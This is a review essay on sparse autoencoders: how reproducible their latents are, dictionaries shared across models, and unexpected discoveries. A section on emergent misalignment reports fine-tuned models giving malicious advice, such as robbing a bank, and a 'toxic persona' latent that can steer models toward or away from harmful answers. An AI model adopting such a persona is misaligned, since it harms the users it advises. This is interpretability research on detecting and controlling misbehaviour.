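When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of them. The share would have been 1.3 per cent if the autoencoders had sampled evenly from a common pool, so they did not. Latents that were active more often were more likely to recur in every run, though there were many exceptions. Perhaps the model has a huge number of features that any one run is unlikely to find, or many latents are products of a particular run.

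Latents without a partner were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Interpretable latents are therefore not always reproducible. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

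Their percentages depend heavily on the autoencoder. The percentage of shared latents fell as dictionaries grew or as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. This helps to reconcile their percentages with the average of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found for two sets of L1 autoencoders on one model. Wang and colleagues' measure was also more lenient, since it had no threshold and compared activity rather than weights. But TopK autoencoders did best at recovering Korznikov and colleagues' planted features, so greater agreement does not make a design more accurate.

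More training text makes latents more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and classifiers using a single latent recognised concepts about as well with either autoencoder. Good reconstruction and classification therefore do not imply that another run would find the same latents.

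Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, autoencoders trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same latents. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same latents. They assume this and do not show that it is true of language models.

The disagreement may matter less than it appears to from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs. Two dictionaries may therefore cover the same subspace with different latents, in which case the subspace is reproducible but the individual latents are partly arbitrary. This would support a form of universality, but not the idea that each latent stands for one feature of the model.

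### How the autoencoder's design affects the comparison

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why different designs find different features. An ordinary latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. If two concepts lie in the same direction and differ only in strength, a latent that detects the weaker one will also be active on the stronger one.

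A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of its most active latents for each input, so it can separate concepts by angle without a flat boundary. But a fixed number is a poor fit if some concepts need one dimension and others need several. Hindupur and colleagues found that autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into them, and that a new autoencoder designed for such concepts could find them.

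The design of the autoencoders can make two models look more or less similar than they are. Dictionaries with the same design may match because they miss the same features, and dictionaries with different designs may differ even when the models are very similar. In Lan and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, for example, the autoencoders had different designs and sizes. Only 7 per cent of feature pairs passed the filters and the SVCCA score was 0.3, but it is unclear how much of this reflects differences between the models.

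### One dictionary for four models

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids having to match separate ones. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this with four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first aligned short stretches of text on which all the tokenizers agreed.

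Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same latents. If latent 500 represents legal text, it should do so in every model, although its direction may differ between models. For half of the training steps, the models jointly determine which latents are active. For the other half, one randomly chosen model determines this for all four. The loss measures how well each model's latents reconstruct its own activations and those of the other three.

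With latents selected separately for each model at test time, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the activations on average. This was 96.6 per cent of the performance of separate autoencoders for each model, which explained 83.1 per cent. Correlations between models were also 1.8 times as high for the activations of shared latents as for those of separately trained latents, which the researchers had paired by best match.

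The second result is weaker evidence for universality than it sounds, because the training directly rewards this agreement. If one model's latents must reconstruct another model's activations, latent 500 has to carry similar information in both. Separately trained latents don't have this constraint, and they often differ even when they come from the same model. The ratio of 1.8 therefore includes both similarity that separate training hides and similarity that joint training creates, and it does not show how much each contributes.

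Ognev and colleagues removed one source of artificial agreement by testing each model alone. When the active latents are selected jointly, every model has the same ones by construction. SPARC, an earlier kind of shared dictionary, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection, but SharedSAE had higher correlations when latents were selected separately for each model. SPARC also explained 63 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations with joint selection, but only 25 per cent when Gemma's latents were selected separately. Testing each model alone does not, however, remove the agreement that the encoders learned in training.

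Training can produce a shared latent only if that latent can be computed from each model's activations, and the results on new text show that many can. The latents of one model could explain about 75 per cent of the variance in another's activations, although that test used all four models to choose which latents were active. The dictionary also worked for new models when the researchers kept its latents fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder. This is a better test of universality than the correlations, because the new models did not affect which latents the dictionary contained.

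The descriptions of latents also transferred between models, which Ognev and colleagues emphasise because the loss has no term for meaning. But descriptions come from the texts on which a latent is active, so if training makes a latent active on the same texts in every model, one description will usually fit them all. These results also don't rule out the text as the source of the similarity, since all four models were given the same passages. Adding a network with random weights to the group would show how well a shared dictionary can work when one of the models has learned nothing.

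### The dispute over convergence

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models become more alike as they grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. This broader idea, called the Platonic representation hypothesis, would make universality less surprising. Ognev and colleagues treat it as a possible explanation of their results, but note that researchers still dispute how far the convergence goes, and cite a 2026 challenge by Koepke and colleagues. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

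Evidence from sparse autoencoders does little to settle this dispute. Convergence is a trend, so testing it requires applying the same measure to models of increasing ability. The comparisons by Wang and by Lan show how similar particular models are, but their scores cannot easily be combined into a trend because the autoencoders differ in design, size and training data. All these comparisons are also between language models trained on similar text, while the more surprising part of the hypothesis concerns models trained on different kinds of data. Lan and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that models converge on universal features.

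The Platonic hypothesis also concerns the overall arrangement of representations, which could converge without models sharing the same features. Two models might place concepts at similar distances from one another even if neither has a unique set of basic directions. This would help explain why autoencoders trained on a single model do not all learn the same features.

### How far the forecast succeeded

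Olah and colleagues forecast the weak form of universality in 2020, and it has held up. Later researchers found many latents with close counterparts in models that differ in starting weights, size or design. The forecast deserves limited credit because it was loose. The recurring base64 latent was a more precise success, but if it had not recurred, that would have counted against the training run rather than against universality.

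Strong universality, the claim that different models have the same set of features, is in more doubt. Autoencoders trained on the same model often find different latents, so they cannot show that the claim is true. They cannot rule it out either, because differences between the latents found in two models may come from the autoencoders.

The successes add little support to the superposition hypothesis, which does not imply that different models form the same features. Anyone who expected networks to pick up the regular patterns in their training text would have expected many of the same matches. The correspondence in depth between Pythia and Mamba is harder to explain from the training text alone. It is evidence that the two models process text in similar stages, but it would be just as likely if neither used superposition.

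## What did sparse autoencoders reveal that nobody was looking for?

By 2023, Bricken and colleagues expected every successful training run to produce a base64 latent, but they did not expect one for a particular kind of base64. Researchers don't specify which concepts a sparse autoencoder should find, so it can return some that they would not have thought of. The circles for days of the week and the latents for "the" in physics writing were other surprises.

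An unexpected finding may be a fact about a model, a fact about the world, or evidence for the theory behind the method, but it is seldom all three. For instance, the latent for "pone" and other abbreviations of PLOS journals was active on about 0.02 per cent of tokens. The researchers inferred that these abbreviations make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the Pile, the text on which they had trained the model. This is a fact about the Pile, which evidently contains a lot of scientific writing. Anyone can confirm it by counting, and it would be true whether or not networks use superposition.

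Researchers can therefore discover a lot with a method whose theory remains unconfirmed. After finding millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues considered the theory of features and superposition useful in practice, but wrote that it "still isn't that tested".

### Base64 that encodes readable text

Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters, using letters, digits and two symbols. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know why the single base64 latent in their smallest dictionary had become three in the main one.

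The letter and digit latents' predictions differed mainly in that the digit latent gave much lower scores to digits as the next token. This difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, rather than from anything about base64. The tokenizer keeps neighbouring digits together, so it splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". After a token made of digits, the next token will therefore not be a digit, even in a random string.

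The third latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that it might respond to base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than images or other data. To check, the researchers decoded the strings that most activated each of the three latents. Decoding works only on groups of four characters, and an excerpt can start in the middle of a group, so they searched for the stretches that decoded to the most printable characters. Only the third latent's top examples contained stretches of readable text.

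Long readable stretches are very unlikely to appear by chance. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, 95 stand for printable characters, so the chance that nine random bytes are all printable is

$$\left(\frac{95}{256}\right)^9 \approx 0.0001$$

The check still has a weakness, because the researchers got their idea from text that strongly activated the latent and then tested it on similar text. A more convincing test would encode new sentences and new random data, and check whether the latent activates differently on the two.

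The latent also doesn't imply that the network can decode base64. The bytes for printable characters fall in a limited range, so the first character of each group of four is always a capital letter from I to Z or a lowercase letter from a to f. A network could learn such patterns, along with common fragments such as "ICAg", without recovering the original text.

Nobody predicted this latent, but it is easy to explain afterwards. Encoded text continues differently from encoded images, so a network that distinguishes them will make better predictions. The same would be true of a network with a neuron for every feature. The latent might even come from the input text alone, since typical fragments of the two kinds differ regardless of the network. Looking for a similar latent in a network with shuffled weights would help test this.

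Bricken and colleagues compared their surprise with the discovery of unexpected features in vision models. Researchers had found some of those features by examining individual neurons, so unexpected finds do not always require a sparse autoencoder.

### Latents trained on text that respond to images

Templeton and colleagues found that latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions responded to pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. They took this as a good sign for the method but did not claim to have predicted it.

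An autoencoder trained on text might have learned patterns that apply only to words, or the network might have used one direction for the bridge's name and another for its appearance. A latent should respond to both the word and the picture if it matches a direction that the network uses for both. The linear representation hypothesis implies that a concept corresponds to a direction, but not that the word and the picture share it. There was some reason to expect a shared direction, because Gabriel Goh and colleagues had already reported neurons that respond to one subject in several forms, in models trained on both images and text.

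The result may therefore be an unanticipated confirmation of the theory. Nobody appears to have forecast it, and nobody had to change the theory to fit it, but it follows from the theory only with an added assumption about how the model combines text and images.

The image result is useful mainly as evidence against Heap and colleagues' suggestion that latents may merely reflect the sparse structure of text. We would not expect a random network to give similar activations to a photograph of a bridge and a sentence about it, so the result is better evidence of learned features than a high interpretability score is. Like steering, though, it is not evidence for superposition in particular, since a simple average of activations might give the same result.

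Templeton and colleagues chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the examples don't show how many latents respond to the same concepts in images. Researchers could measure this by picking latents at random, describing them from text alone, and using the descriptions to predict which images will activate them.

### Latents for known and unknown names

When a user asks about a person who doesn't exist, a chatbot may say it has no information or invent an answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for latents that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't.

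They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about each. If a model got at least two facts right, they counted the entity as known. If it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown, and they discarded the cases in between. They used half of the entities to find latents and kept 40 per cent for later tests. The score of each latent was

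$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_{\text{known}}$ is the share of known entities on which the latent is active and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown ones. A latent active on 80 per cent of known players and 5 per cent of unknown players would score 0.75 for players. To find latents that worked for every kind of entity, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four kinds and chose the latent for which this was highest. They found the latents for unknown entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

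In the smaller model, the best "known" latent was active on Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the best "unknown" latent was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and an invented film called *20 Angry Men*. The team also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had expected, the "unknown" latents were more active on these titles and the "known" latents less active, though some of the titles may have appeared in the training text.

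Steering showed that these latents affect the model's behavior. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities, with ten random latents as a control. Turning up the "unknown" latent made the model refuse almost every time, and removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Turning up the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

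Ferrando and colleagues were particularly struck that the latents came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions as a chatbot. They suggest that chat training reused a mechanism the model already had. They also found part of that mechanism by turning up the "unknown" latent, which made the attention heads that retrieve facts attend less to the name, even for names the model could normally answer questions about.

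But the researchers were looking for these latents, and had labelled the entities in order to find them. They acknowledge that Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva had already shown that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations for a name could indicate how accurately the model would answer questions about it. Someone could therefore have forecast that the signal existed. It was less obvious that one latent would work for players, films, cities and songs, or that it would control refusals.

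Another possibility is that the latents track how familiar a name is rather than whether the model can recall facts about it, since well-known entities appear more often in text. Testing the latents on famous names about which the model gets everything wrong would help to distinguish the two.

In a separate search, the team found a latent that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the latent would be more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. That is better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but not enough to warn of errors reliably. In ordinary text, the latent responded to things like a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

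### Personas and misbehaviour that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to investigate the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

The researchers reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers then took an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer, and compared latent activity before and after the harmful training on 44 test questions. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, steered the original model with each, and selected the ten that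 most strongly controlled misbehaviour.

The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's rules by asking it to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Turning up the toxic persona latent made the original model malicious, and turning it down made the harmful models behave better.

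The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. An unpleasant character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character. The character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model's misbehaviour spreads beyond bad advice.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the latent could give early warning of misbehaviour. Its activity increased after training on data in which only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, when the model's misbehaviour score was still zero. The score began to rise when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The latent also perfectly separated the misbehaving models they examined from the well-behaved ones, but this was not a fully independent test, because they had ranked the latents by how much their activity increased in nine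 misbehaving models.

The persona latents were a surprise, but researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, could easily reproduce it, and had a list of questions that brought it out. Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward case. When they repeated the first step using only the harmful training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that increased most. However, someone would then have had to recognise that these latents were important without knowing what misbehaviour to expect.

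*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) reported similar latents in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened latents for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and role-play prompts, and weakened latents connected with safety and being an assistant. Steering with a single latent made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Steering latents in the opposite direction returned misbehaving models almost to normal.

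The new part of the study is about where the personas come from. The researchers searched one million web documents from a public training dataset for material connected with the latents that influenced misbehaviour, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

By then, persona latents were no longer unexpected. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that models learn such characters from their original training text, so the 2026 study is closer to a successful prediction than a chance discovery. Its search through documents was a fairly weak test, though, because stories about villains are common and a search using a latent that responds to villains will naturally find them. Training a model without such stories would show more directly whether they create the latent.

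### Discoveries about proteins, headlines and speeches

Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to learn about the world from a trained network. *InterPLM* (2024) applies the method to ESM-2, a protein language model that learns from chains of amino acids much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Some of the latents matched properties that biologists had already recorded in protein databases, and others appeared coherent but matched no existing label.

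If a latent is active on nearly every protein with a certain label and also on one without it, the label may be missing from that protein's database entry. *InterPLM* demonstrates this use and describes some of the unmatched patterns as potentially new protein motifs, which are short patterns that recur in different proteins. Whether such a pattern is real or important depends on the protein's biology, and a clear description of the latent can't establish it.

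In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an autoencoder on vectors that each represent a whole text, selects latents that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each selected latent. Each description is a hypothesis that researchers can test.

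The datasets included headlines from the website Upworthy, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. The method suggested that headlines expressing surprise attract more clicks, while questions addressed to the reader attract fewer. In the speeches, it linked discussion of illegal immigration with Republicans and criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy with Democrats.

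The researchers held out 4,400 pairs of headlines, 12,000 speeches and 10,000 reviews to test the hypotheses. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any rival method. At a 5 per cent threshold, about three of the 60 would pass by chance. On two datasets, the method produced hypotheses that earlier detailed studies had missed.

These hypotheses are small forecasts, since the researchers stated each one before testing it on new data. They are forecasts about readers and politicians, though, and their success says little about how networks store information. A result that Movva and colleagues proved helps to explain why. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts that have some property and texts that do not. If $Z$ means that a latent is active and $\hat Z$ means that its description fits the text, then for outcomes between 0 and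 1,

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how badly the description matches the latent. Suppose a latent is active on 10 per cent of texts and changes the average outcome by 0.15, and its description also fits 10 per cent of texts. If the description fits 90 per cent of the texts that activate the latent, then $\delta$ is $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11. The described property must therefore change the average outcome by at least 0.04. The proof works for any variable with a good description, including a neuron, and does not involve superposition.

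### Discovery as the method's strength

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are best at discovery. They reviewed two large comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler methods. One was the study of steering on Gemma 2 models, in which prompting worked better. In the other, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or wrongly labelled.

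In all these tasks, someone chooses the concept first. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so it unsurprisingly offers a classifier no advantage. Prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions. But neither classifiers nor prompting gives researchers a list of concepts they have not thought of.

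In the successes in their review, the researchers did start without choosing a concept. In one, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model completed a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Further experiments in which they changed the model's activations supported this. In another, Tjuatja and Neubig found that a larger language model was better than a smaller one at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

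Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent misses many headlines that express surprise, a researcher can still use it to test whether surprise attracts clicks. A content filter that relied on the same latent would fail on the headlines it missed.

This is a sensible account of where the method is useful, but the researchers who proposed it already knew which studies had succeeded, so it accommodates those results rather than predicting them. One of their two main examples of success, HypotheSAEs, was also their own work. New cases would test the account better. If it is right, a simple classifier trained to detect toxic personas should do at least as well as the toxic persona latent, now that researchers know what to look for.

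### Selection and simpler methods

A dictionary with millions of latents will contain some striking ones by chance. If one latent in 10,000 seemed remarkable by chance, the largest Claude dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, would contain about 1,200 of them. Templeton and colleagues found many of their most memorable categories by looking through the latents by hand. When they asked Claude innocuous questions about itself, the most distinctive active latents included ones for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts. They warned against reading much into this, because a model may use a latent for harmful AI when saying that it is not harmful itself.

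Selection is a serious problem for claims about typical latents. It matters less for the claim that a particular latent exists and has a particular effect, if researchers test that claim on new material. The entity latents passed such a test on recent songs, and HypotheSAEs passed one on thousands of unseen texts. The decoded base64 strings are weaker evidence because they were the latent's own top examples. To test the persona latents, researchers could put 1,000 random directions through the same selection process and measure how strongly the best ten control misbehaviour.

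Simpler methods might have made some of these discoveries. Ordinary classifiers had already found something close to the entity latents. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, where no autoencoder was needed to see it. The researchers still judged that the autoencoder had helped them progress faster than simpler methods would have.

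HypotheSAEs provides the clearest evidence because its developers compared it directly with other methods, including topic models and prompting a language model. When they left out the autoencoder and selected directly from the text vectors, they got fewer significant hypotheses.

Templeton and colleagues also tried to interpret the vectors they had built from a few examples for their steering comparison. They looked at the texts that most activated each vector, but could not make sense of any of the vectors. Researchers also have to know what they are looking for before they can build such a vector.

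### The verdict on each find

| Find | What it reveals | Was it forecast? | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for base64 that encodes readable text | A distinction made by a small language model | No | Weak, since text patterns alone might produce it |
| Text-trained latents that respond to images | Directions in Claude 3 Sonnet that text and images share | No. A candidate for unanticipated confirmation | Good support for features as directions, but not for superposition |
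| Latents for known and unknown names | A signal in Gemma and Llama that affects refusals | Partly, because earlier classifiers had found a similar signal | Some support for features as directions |
| Toxic persona latent in GPT-4o | A likely reason why misbehaviour spreads | No, although the misbehaviour was known | Some support for features as directions |
| Persona latents in four open models | The same pattern elsewhere, and a possible source in web text | Largely, by the 2025 explanation | Supports the persona explanation rather than superposition |
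| Missing protein annotations | Possible gaps in biological databases | No specific forecast | Almost none |
| Hypotheses about headlines, speeches and reviews | Patterns in what people write and click on | Yes, each one before its test on new data | Almost none |
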